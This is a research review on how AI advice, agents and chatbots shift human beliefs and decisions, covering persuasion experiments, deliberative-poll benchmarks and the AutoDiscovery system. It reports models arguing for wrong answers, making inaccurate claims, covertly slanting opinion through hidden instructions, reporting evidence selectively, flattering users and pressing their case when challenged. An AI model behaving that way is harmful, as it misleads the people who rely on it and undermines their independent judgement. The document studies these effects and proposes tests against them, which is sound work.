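Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the analyst's view before giving its own, or present the best argument for each option. They also recommend showing decision points while the work is under way. Drawing on these ideas, KIberblick advises users to write down which way they lean before prompting the agent, ask for the best case against its recommendation, and record which alternatives they examined themselves. Turner thinks a carefully written instruction file could make an agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide otherwise.

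The trial did not test these remedies, since every agent in it argued for one side. On the 38 decisions where analysts had already taken a position, the agent's stance changed the final choice by about 54 points. The overall effect was 72 points, so the effect on the remaining decisions must have been about 76. Stating a view first may have given some protection, but these analysts chose to state one and may have been more certain to begin with. The dermatology experiment also gives little reason to rely on this remedy, because its physicians all answered before seeing the AI's advice and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

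It would be practical to run a randomised test of whether recording a preference before the agent speaks reduces its influence. Half the analysts would record one and the others would work as before, with coin flips still deciding which option the agent favours. Judging by the margin of error in the original trial, two groups of 50 would probably be enough to detect a fall in the agent's influence from 72 points to about 49. Detecting a smaller reduction would take more analysts, and the total specialist time required would rise quickly because each analyst needs an hour or more.

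Presenting both cases could also have drawbacks. Analysts would have more to read, and those who wanted to delegate the choice may skip to the end and ask which option the agent prefers. KIberblick reports that the researchers want organisations to decide which choices need an expert's own judgement and to set aside time for them. Otherwise, an expert's signature on a recommendation becomes weaker evidence that anyone judged it independently.

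Some decisions may not require choosing a single option. Four choices with two options each produce only 16 estimates, which an agent could calculate quickly. If 14 of the 16 were above the board's threshold, the agent's preferences would hardly matter. If only eight were, the analyst could show the board which choices moved the estimates above or below it. The cooperative's directors probably know better than the analyst or the agent whether they care more about yield per hectare or yield for the money their members spend.

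## People given wrong or deceptive AI advice

Every option that the analysts' agent favoured was defensible, so following its advice was not clearly a mistake. Other researchers have avoided this problem by giving people advice that the researchers knew was false, so anyone who adopted it moved away from the truth. That change may still have been justified if the person had enough reason to trust the adviser.

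### Six questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five online experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could leave any question blank or write "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people seldom describe in writing, so a language model would have had little chance to learn them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

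In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the team repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, the team also varied whether people had money at stake. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question.

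| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (advice always shown), no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (advice always shown), money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

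When no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time overall, compared with 27.5% without it. They were also far more confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. The average rose from 37.7 without AI to 73.5 with it when money was at stake, and from 29.6 to 75.9 when it was not. People who declined to answer cannot account for this gap, because even if all of them rated their confidence at zero, the remaining answers without AI would have averaged only about 36.

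People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it. Not all of those correct answers would have shown knowledge, though. The team accepted "a car" for the vehicle that one character drives, and green, brown or blue for the turtle, so someone who had seen neither film could easily have guessed both.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly when they followed the model, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that the team had picked questions this model gets wrong. When the team put the same questions to three leading models, all three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone used to models like those might reasonably be 75% sure of an AI's answer. The experiments are therefore strong evidence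 that an unreliable assistant can mislead people, but weaker evidence that those people reasoned badly.

Two more groups would have made the results easier to interpret. Showing one group the same wrong answers, but attributing them to a website or another person, would have tested whether the effect is particular to AI. Giving another group an AI that is usually right would have shown how much people lose by distrusting it.

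### What money did and did not repair

With money at stake, people consulted the model on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 without it. Money also raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments. Consulting the model less can't fully explain this, because accuracy also rose from 7% to 14% when the advice appeared automatically, so some people must have read the advice and rejected it. Even with money at stake, people with AI were right only a little over half as often as people without AI.

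Money did much less to restore people's willingness to decline. Among those with AI, the rate rose by about six percentage points in the last two experiments, where a reminder of the payment rule accompanied every question, and hardly at all in the third. The payment rule suggests a reason. Someone with a probability p of being right can expect to earn

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.5. People with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so answering must have looked like a good bet to most of them. A penalty for errors encourages people to decline when they are unsure, but these people were not unsure. At the rates in the fourth experiment, the average person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 3 cents.

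### Persuaders paid to argue for right and wrong answers

The film experiments tested only bad advice. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared good and bad advice from the same advisers. They paid 888 people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions, which covered trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts of events. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the team randomly assigned the human or Claude to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

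The team gave the quiz takers some warning, telling them that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised and lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

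These figures allow a rough version of Finnveden's test of whether an AI is more persuasive when its claims are true. Claude's truthful arguments removed 41% of the errors that people made alone (12.2 of 29.8 points). Its deceptive arguments removed 22% of the correct answers (15.1 of 70.2). For the human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. People clearly resisted false arguments more than true ones, whoever made them. True arguments were 1.9 times as effective as false ones for Claude and 2.4 times for the humans, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, but there was no sign that being true helped its arguments more than it helped theirs.

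Deception cost more than honesty gained because most people already had the right answer. If people responded in the same way whatever the mix of true and false advice, Claude would have to argue for the right answer more than 55% of the time for its users to benefit:

15.1 / (12.2 + 15.1) = 0.55.

In a follow-up with partly different questions, correct advice from DeepSeek v3 raised people's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 17.5. At those rates, the advice would have to be correct about 68% of the time for the gains to offset the losses.

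People learned to distrust the AI. On the first question, they were about 13 points more likely to choose an answer Claude argued for than one a human persuader argued for, but this lead shrank by about a point per question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. In an exploratory analysis, people who had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it became less willing to follow it afterwards, with agreement falling from 72.6% to 60.5%. Catching human persuaders in the same way made no clear difference to how often people agreed with them. People can only learn this way if they already know some of the answers, and the film quiz gave most people little chance to notice when the model was wrong.

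### More claims, and more false ones

Researchers can seldom say which political opinion is correct, but they can check the facts a persuader cites. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models, most of which were instructed to change the participants' minds. The team used another model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

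The models were most persuasive when the team told them to supply facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. Across strategies, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement on a 100-point scale. But models that made more claims tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use evidence, compared with 78% otherwise.

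Conversations in the most persuasive set-ups contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. That works out to about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 overall, but also 15.5 accurate ones, compared with 4.7.

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. After controlling for the total number of claims, the team found no evidence that making more false claims made a model more persuasive. The team also told one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Errors may be a by-product of asking a model for more evidence than it has.

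Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. But the seven studies they analyzed used older models, and more than half of the comparisons involved a single written message instead of a conversation.

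Much of AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters came from the amount of text it wrote. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. The limit also cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Because length, speed and claims all changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of claims, but persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

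People were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Judging a research assistant by asking users how much they learned would therefore not protect a company against an assistant that fabricates claims.

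Evidence is mixed on whether confident wording makes AI more persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more than human persuaders, which statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its 7.6-point lead in getting people to choose its answer. In the experiments with debaters, AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and confidence of AI responses to 304 people. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs, but made fewer people change sides.

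People without an opinion need much less persuading. In the film experiments, the team told the model to answer briefly, and its short wrong answers still misled most participants. Detailed arguments probably matter more when people already have an opinion.

Most of the change in political opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. An evaluation that records beliefs only at the end of a session could greatly overstate a tool's lasting influence.

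### Misleading people with true claims

An assistant can also mislead people by choosing which true claims to report. Suppose there are eight equally good studies of a treatment. Four suggest that it works, and each of these doubles the odds that it does. The other four suggest that it doesn't, and each of these halves the odds. A reader who starts at 50% and sees all eight should end at

2⁴ × (1/2)⁴ = 1 to 1, or 50%.

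Now suppose the assistant reports only the four favourable studies, and the reader believes that these are all there are. The reader should end at

2⁴ = 16 to 1, or 94%.

An assistant that invented four favourable studies would have the same effect as the selective assistant, but a fact-checker could catch the invention. A fact-checker who examined the selective assistant's claims one by one would find no errors.

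The reader updated reasonably given what they knew, but ended up far from the 50% that the whole literature supports. If they had known that the assistant was arguing for the treatment and could have found four favourable studies whether or not the treatment worked, they should have stayed at 50%. The causal analysts, whose agent was honest but one-sided, were in a similar position.

To detect selective reporting, investigators need to compare what an assistant reported with what it could have reported. They could also measure how selective reporting affects beliefs by randomly giving users either a balanced or a one-sided sample from the same set of studies. If warning users that the evidence might be one-sided brought the two groups' credences closer together, that would suggest users can discount selected evidence.

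### A hidden slant in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an AI could change people's opinions without disclosing that aim. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

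This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade anyone. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw the subject mentioned. When it came up, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the arguments reached, which is still small. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

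These results are less reassuring about research assistants, because researchers ask an assistant about the question they want to answer. A side experiment that the same team ran before the main trial is a closer comparison. The team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable slant moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

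### Consultants who challenged the model

Most people in these experiments were members of the public. Professionals might do better, because many of them check advice before using it. The Harvard Business School working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader* covers a study in which management consultants at Boston Consulting Group checked GPT-4's answers to a business problem. According to Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, the model argued harder when consultants challenged it instead of reconsidering, and appealed to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it gave them large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested.

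Stackpole puts the number of consultants in the study at 244. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, put it at 72, which may be the number whose conversations the researchers analysed. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* reports that the model escalated after all 132 attempts to check its work.

A pattern may have no exceptions partly because persuasion is defined broadly. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in simulated everyday conversations with five models that had not been instructed to persuade. Of 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique, most often an appeal to logic. By that standard, almost any reasoned answer to a challenge counts as persuasion.

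A good adviser should also defend a correct answer when someone wrongly challenges it. Downes, a writer on education technology, doubts that the business problem had a correct answer, and points out that the model dates from 2023. More forceful arguments also don't necessarily change minds. A before-and-after study could compare the effect of these replies with the effect of replies in which a model lists the weak points of its own answer.

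The study gives a good reason not to check a model's answer only by asking the same model about it. A consultant who recalculates a figure or opens the original source doesn't depend on the model's reply. The researchers also suggest running separate automated evaluators alongside the model. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author, went further than this evidence allows when she told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of relying on a person to review an AI's work.

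### How far expertise protects

Experts are more likely to know the right answer before they see any advice, and they may be less willing to give it up. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were 36 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right, compared with 60 points for inexperienced ones. The gap was therefore about 40% smaller for the very experienced radiologists, but still large.

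Knowledge also seems to help people resist political persuasion a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures are differences between AI and human persuaders, so they don't show how far either moved well-informed people.

Other results suggest that expertise offers almost no protection. The causal analysts usually chose whatever their agent favoured, and the manipulated prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as students. But neither group faced a question with one correct answer. Unlike a radiologist who recognises a wrong diagnosis, an analyst offered a defensible method has no mistake to reject. This could explain why the findings differ, although the experiments also differed in their tasks, advice and participants.

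Even if expertise protects people from bad advice in their own field, researchers often use an assistant for the parts of a project they know least about. A biologist who asks which statistical test to use may depend on the answer nearly as much as someone trying to recall a piece of trivia.

One experiment could test both claims by giving the same specialists questions inside and outside their field, some with known answers and some that call for judgement. Researchers would record each specialist's credence, then randomly assign whether the assistant gives right or wrong advice on the factual questions and which option it recommends on the others. If expertise protects people by helping them recognise errors, the specialists should resist wrong answers in their own field but follow the assistant about as often as anyone else on questions of judgement.

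## Deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence

Many research judgements, like opinions about a wealth tax, cannot be scored against a correct answer. The 2019 forecasting experiment dealt with this by asking people to predict what one trusted researcher would conclude. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) relies instead on a trusted process, the deliberative poll. It compares how people's opinions changed after talking with an AI to how other people's opinions had changed in deliberative polls on the same proposals. People who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree on a fair way to think about one, so they could accept this comparison without first settling which way opinion ought to move.

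### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them briefing materials that set out the competing arguments. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same survey again. At the first deliberative poll, which Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe in *Considered Opinions*, 301 people met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss rising crime.

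*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) describes a 2009 event in which 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. Two months later, they were about 0.4 points more favourable to immigration, on a scale from 0 to 10, than expected from a control group of 729 people who had stayed at home. The effect on support for fighting climate change was about the same size. People chose whether to attend, but adjusting for differences in gender, education and interest in politics hardly changed the results.

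### Comparing conversations with polls

Hewitt and colleagues took their standard from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Six topics were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and six were about how chatbots should behave.

The team then recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked them to rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. It randomly assigned about three quarters of them to discuss that topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The rest talked to a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Everyone then rated the proposals again. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, and they moved opinion less than models that had such instructions in earlier experiments.

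The AI conversations tended to raise support for proposals where the polls had raised it, relative to the other proposals. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and it held within groups defined by party or by initial opinion. Among people who had discussed travel, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

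The contrast with the travel group is weaker evidence than it looks. That group was a third the size of the other, so its average changes were about 1.7 times as noisy, and a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two associations differed would be more convincing. The travel group also had no reason to spend ten minutes thinking about taxes. A third group that wrote down arguments about taxes without an AI would show how much of the change people could have produced on their own.

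A correlation across proposals also doesn't show whether the AI changed support in the same direction as the poll, or by the same amount. Suppose a poll changes average support for three proposals by +0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, and an AI changes it by +1.5, +1 and +0.5. The correlation is perfect, although the AI moved people the wrong way on the third proposal and 1 point too far on the other two. An evaluator who cares about the size of the AI's influence would also need to report the average absolute difference between the two sets of changes.

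The six models had similar effects. Hewitt and colleagues found a significant difference between them on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01), and 12 independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time. Participants did notice differences in quality, rating DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and giving GPT-5 lower marks on most of these measures. As in the persuasion experiments, users' opinions of a conversation were a poor guide to how it had changed their beliefs.

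### Disagreement after the conversation

Disagreement shrank in the polls but not in the AI conversations. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). The standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, although the rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

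Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. A stranger with the opposite politics is less likely to do that. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it is unclear whether people's views should end up closer together.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2023 chatbot poll, using participants from four countries. The variance of opinion on a typical question fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated, but it also fell by 5.8% among people who only answered the survey twice. Much of the convergence may therefore not have come from deliberation. An honest discussion can also show people that they disagree more than they thought. In a similar event in 2022, variance rose on 28 of 71 questions among those who deliberated and on only two among those who did not.

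Goyal and colleagues also measured how much the order of people's support for a proposal changed, for example when a sceptic came to favour it more than someone who had supported it. In 2023, the order changed more among those who deliberated than in the control group on 41 of 44 questions. The same measure could help test the sycophancy explanation. If a model pushed everyone a little further towards the side they already favoured, the spread of opinion would grow but people would stay in roughly the same order.

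### Do people change their minds for good reasons?

The comparison depends on the assumption that opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. The team states this openly in a companion essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt). If the changes came mostly from a wish to fit in, an AI that reproduced them would deserve no credit.

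Sanders tried to find what caused the changes in the European poll, but could not. He considered whether participants were unusually open to change, learned more about politics, had good group discussions or conformed to their group, and whether experts, politicians, documents or other participants clarified their thinking. He estimated 72 possible effects, covering all but the first of these explanations. Four were significant, about as many as expected by chance, and one of those ran opposite to his prediction. But he relied partly on participants' own ratings of what had helped them, which are a crude way to detect a good argument. His result does not prove the assumption, but it gives little reason to reject it.

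Transcripts provide more direct evidence. *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analysed 75 hours of discussion from a 2004 online poll. On four issues, people who received more reasoned arguments from liberal participants moved in a liberal direction. On three of the four, people who received more reasoned arguments from conservative participants moved in a conservative direction. Gains in factual knowledge did not predict opinion change. Goyal and colleagues found something similar in 116 student discussion groups. Opinion moved towards the side that speakers in the group had supported, and moved more strongly when the speakers had justified their views. Whether the arguments were new made no clear difference.

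These studies suggest that arguments matter, but neither measured whether the arguments were good. In the student groups, a language model scored justification by looking for "examples or anecdotes", and a vivid anecdote can be a bad reason to change one's mind about national policy. Both studies are also observational. People may aim their best arguments at listeners who already seem persuadable, and a group that is already moving towards a proposal will voice more support for it.

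The changes may also depend on who happens to attend. Westwood's sample contained more people with liberal opinions, and each liberal argument was associated with a larger shift. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume people in a different random sample would have changed their minds in much the same way. Repeating a poll would test this. If the changes in two polls on the same proposals had a correlation of 0.64, even an AI that reproduced the process perfectly would have an expected correlation of at most √0.64 = 0.8 with either poll. The second poll should also use different experts and briefing materials, because everyone at a single event may respond to the same unusually eloquent speaker.

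### The right direction for the wrong reasons

Even if deliberative polls change minds for good reasons, an AI can produce the same average change for bad ones. Suppose 60% of people rate a proposal at 7 and the other 40% rate it at 3, so the average is 5.4. A flattering AI agrees with everybody, and the two groups move to 8 and 2, which raises the average to 5.6. A deliberative poll could raise the average by the same 0.2 points because people learned that the proposal was cheaper than they had thought.

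Flattery probably isn't the main explanation for the results so far. It would raise support for every proposal among people who began as supporters, whichever way the poll had gone, but Hewitt and colleagues found that the association held within such groups. Their data can't rule out faulty or one-sided arguments as an explanation, so Kroner Dale and colleagues recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether an AI makes people's factual beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

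For similar reasons, they do not want developers to train models towards a higher score. They regard a correlation near zero, or a negative one, as a warning, but do not claim that a correlation of one is ideal, because an AI might have information that the poll's participants never heard and rightly move people the other way. Training would also make the score less informative. A model rewarded for matching 65 known opinion changes could learn which way to push people on each proposal, which may be easier than helping them think.

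### What a version for experts would need

Hewitt and colleagues tested members of the public on policy questions. They did not test their idea on experts who use an AI research assistant, and applying it to such experts would require a new kind of reference.

Suppose the question is whether a disputed mechanism explains most cases of a disease, and no decisive experiment is likely for years. Investigators could recruit specialists, record each one's credence, and randomly assign them to three groups. A panel would read the full evidence and debate it over several days. A second group would spend a few hours on the question with the assistant, and a third would spend the same time with an ordinary search engine. Here is one possible result:

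| Group | Average credence before | Average credence after | Share of the panel's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100% |
| AI assistant | 0.40 | 0.55 | 75% |
| Search engine | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |

People who used the assistant moved three quarters of the way to the panel's position, compared with half of the way for people who used the search engine. The assistant's own contribution is the difference, 0.05.

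The panel's average update should be compared only with the average update of a similar group, because individuals should not all update by the same amount. A specialist who starts at 0.90 cannot rise by 0.20. One who had already read most of the evidence should move less than one who had read none of it, for the same reason that the radiologists should not have counted an X-ray twice. The panel and the assistant's users should be randomly assigned from the same pool, so that their starting points and prior knowledge are similar on average.

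The panel's members should state their credences privately before reading, after reading and after the debate. The biosecurity survey could not separate the effect of a trial's results from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts, and the measurement after reading would help separate the two. If credences changed almost entirely during the debate, investigators could check the recordings for a strong argument or a forceful professor. Specialists from opposing camps should choose the evidence together, since any selection can favour one side.

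Investigators would also have to compare participants' reasons. Each participant could name the two or three findings that most affected their credence, and reviewers who did not know the participant's group could check whether those findings exist and support the conclusion. An assistant that led people to the panel's credence of 0.60 by citing an invented study would then fail the test.

### The price of a panel, and the risk of believing it

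Deliberation is expensive even with ordinary citizens. The organisers of the European poll paid for travel, three days in a hotel and a daily fee, and the online poll in 2004 offered many participants $200 for five hours of discussion. A panel of 12 specialists working eight hours a day for three days would spend 288 hours on a single question, so twenty questions would take about three years of one person's working time.

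The result would still be imprecise. If individual updates had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 12 people would have a margin of error of more than 0.1, even before allowing for their influence on one another. Detecting a true difference of 0.05 between the assistant and the search engine would take about 250 specialists in each group if they considered only one question. Using many questions would reduce the number of people needed but require more panels.

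The references would also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years of the poll, and some scientific questions change faster. To save money, Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to try each new model on simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. Simulating a voter's reaction to a tax proposal is already difficult, and simulating what would convince a specialist in their own field may be harder.

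A more serious danger is that people will treat the panel's conclusion as the truth. Suppose the published studies favour the mechanism because researchers rarely publish failures. The panel reads them and moves to 0.80. One assistant summarises the same studies and brings its users to 0.80, while another finds the unpublished failures and leaves its users at 0.50. The second assistant would score worse against the panel even though it did better research.

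Running two panels separately would reveal some of these problems. If one ended at 0.60 and the other at 0.45, a 0.05 gap between two tools would mean very little. Agreement within one panel is a poor substitute for comparing two. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion hardly brought the scores of two independent committees closer together. Two panels could still agree and be wrong if they read the same biased literature.

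Investigators could therefore include some questions that will soon have answers, such as whether an ongoing replication will succeed. They would have little reason to trust the panel's updates on the other questions unless deliberation improved its Brier score on these. An improvement would justify some trust, though perhaps less on conceptual questions than on predictions about experiments. If an assistant's users still ended up with beliefs far from the panel's, investigators should read both groups' arguments before deciding which group was wrong.

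## A discovery system rewarded for belief change

The studies so far measured belief change after people had used a tool or seen new evidence. AutoDiscovery, an AI system that explores datasets, is designed to seek belief change. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), not the Agarwal team that studied radiologists, describe the system in *AUTODISCOVERY*. Given a dataset but no research question, it proposes and tests hypotheses, and searches further where the results have reversed a language model's expectations. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, helped develop the system and hosts a version online. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May 2026.

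### How the system measures surprise

For each hypothesis, AutoDiscovery goes through four steps:

1. A language model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about its result.
2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. The answers form the prior.
3. Other copies of the model write the analysis code, run it, check it and summarise the result.
4. The system shows the model the result and asks 30 more times. All 60 answers form the posterior.

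The prior and posterior are Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and becomes narrower as a and b grow. If the model answers "true" k times out of n before the analysis and m times out of n after it, then

prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m).

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

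surprise = ∫ posterior(θ) × log[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)] dθ.

Agarwal and colleagues also required the belief to change direction. The surprise counts as zero unless the mean crosses 0.5 or moves to or from exactly 0.5. The table shows three cases with 30 answers at each stage.

| "True" before | "True" after | Prior | Posterior | Mean | Divergence | Counts as surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
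| 9 | 27 | Beta(10, 22) | Beta(37, 25) | 0.31 → 0.60 | 5.48 | Yes |
| 18 | 30 | Beta(19, 13) | Beta(49, 13) | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.24 | No |
| 14 | 17 | Beta(15, 17) | Beta(32, 30) | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.24 | Yes |

The original search gave every surprising result the same reward, so it rewarded the tiny change in the last row as much as the large one in the first.

The posterior is also less Bayesian than it looks, because it averages the model's answers from before and after the analysis. If a model answers "false" 30 times before and "true" 30 times after, the posterior is 0.5, however decisive the result. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the answers because GPT-4o otherwise responded as if it had no prior. They gave it 25 facts for and 25 against a hypothesis to which it had assigned a credence of 0.96. Its new answers alone implied 0.51, and averaging put the posterior at 0.74. But new evidence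 should be weighted by its quality, which asking the model the same question more often does not improve.

In February 2026 the team revised the method. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and users can set the weight of the evidence. The reward grows with the change in the mean.

### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each branch leads to follow-up hypotheses that the model proposes after seeing the earlier results on that branch. To decide where to look next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, which gives each branch the score

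share of surprising results + C × √(2 log(visits to parent) / visits to branch).

The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, the second favours branches the system has rarely tried, and C sets the balance between the two terms.

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. They compared it with four simpler strategies: proposing each hypothesis independently, following a single line of enquiry, always expanding the most rewarding branch, and keeping only the best eight candidates at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprising results than these strategies and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. With a newer model, o4-mini, it did no better than always expanding the most rewarding branch.

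This comparison measures how efficiently each strategy finds results that reverse the model's beliefs, but not how many of those results are true. Members of the team also checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully carried out. That is reassuring about the code, but a faithful analysis can still find a chance pattern.

### The model's surprise and an expert's

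All these beliefs belong to a language model. To find out whether people would be surprised too, Agarwal and colleagues recruited people on Prolific with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field. Three people judged each of more than 500 hypotheses. These came from the standard system and from three versions that instead asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

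| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interest rating (0–1) | Usefulness rating (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
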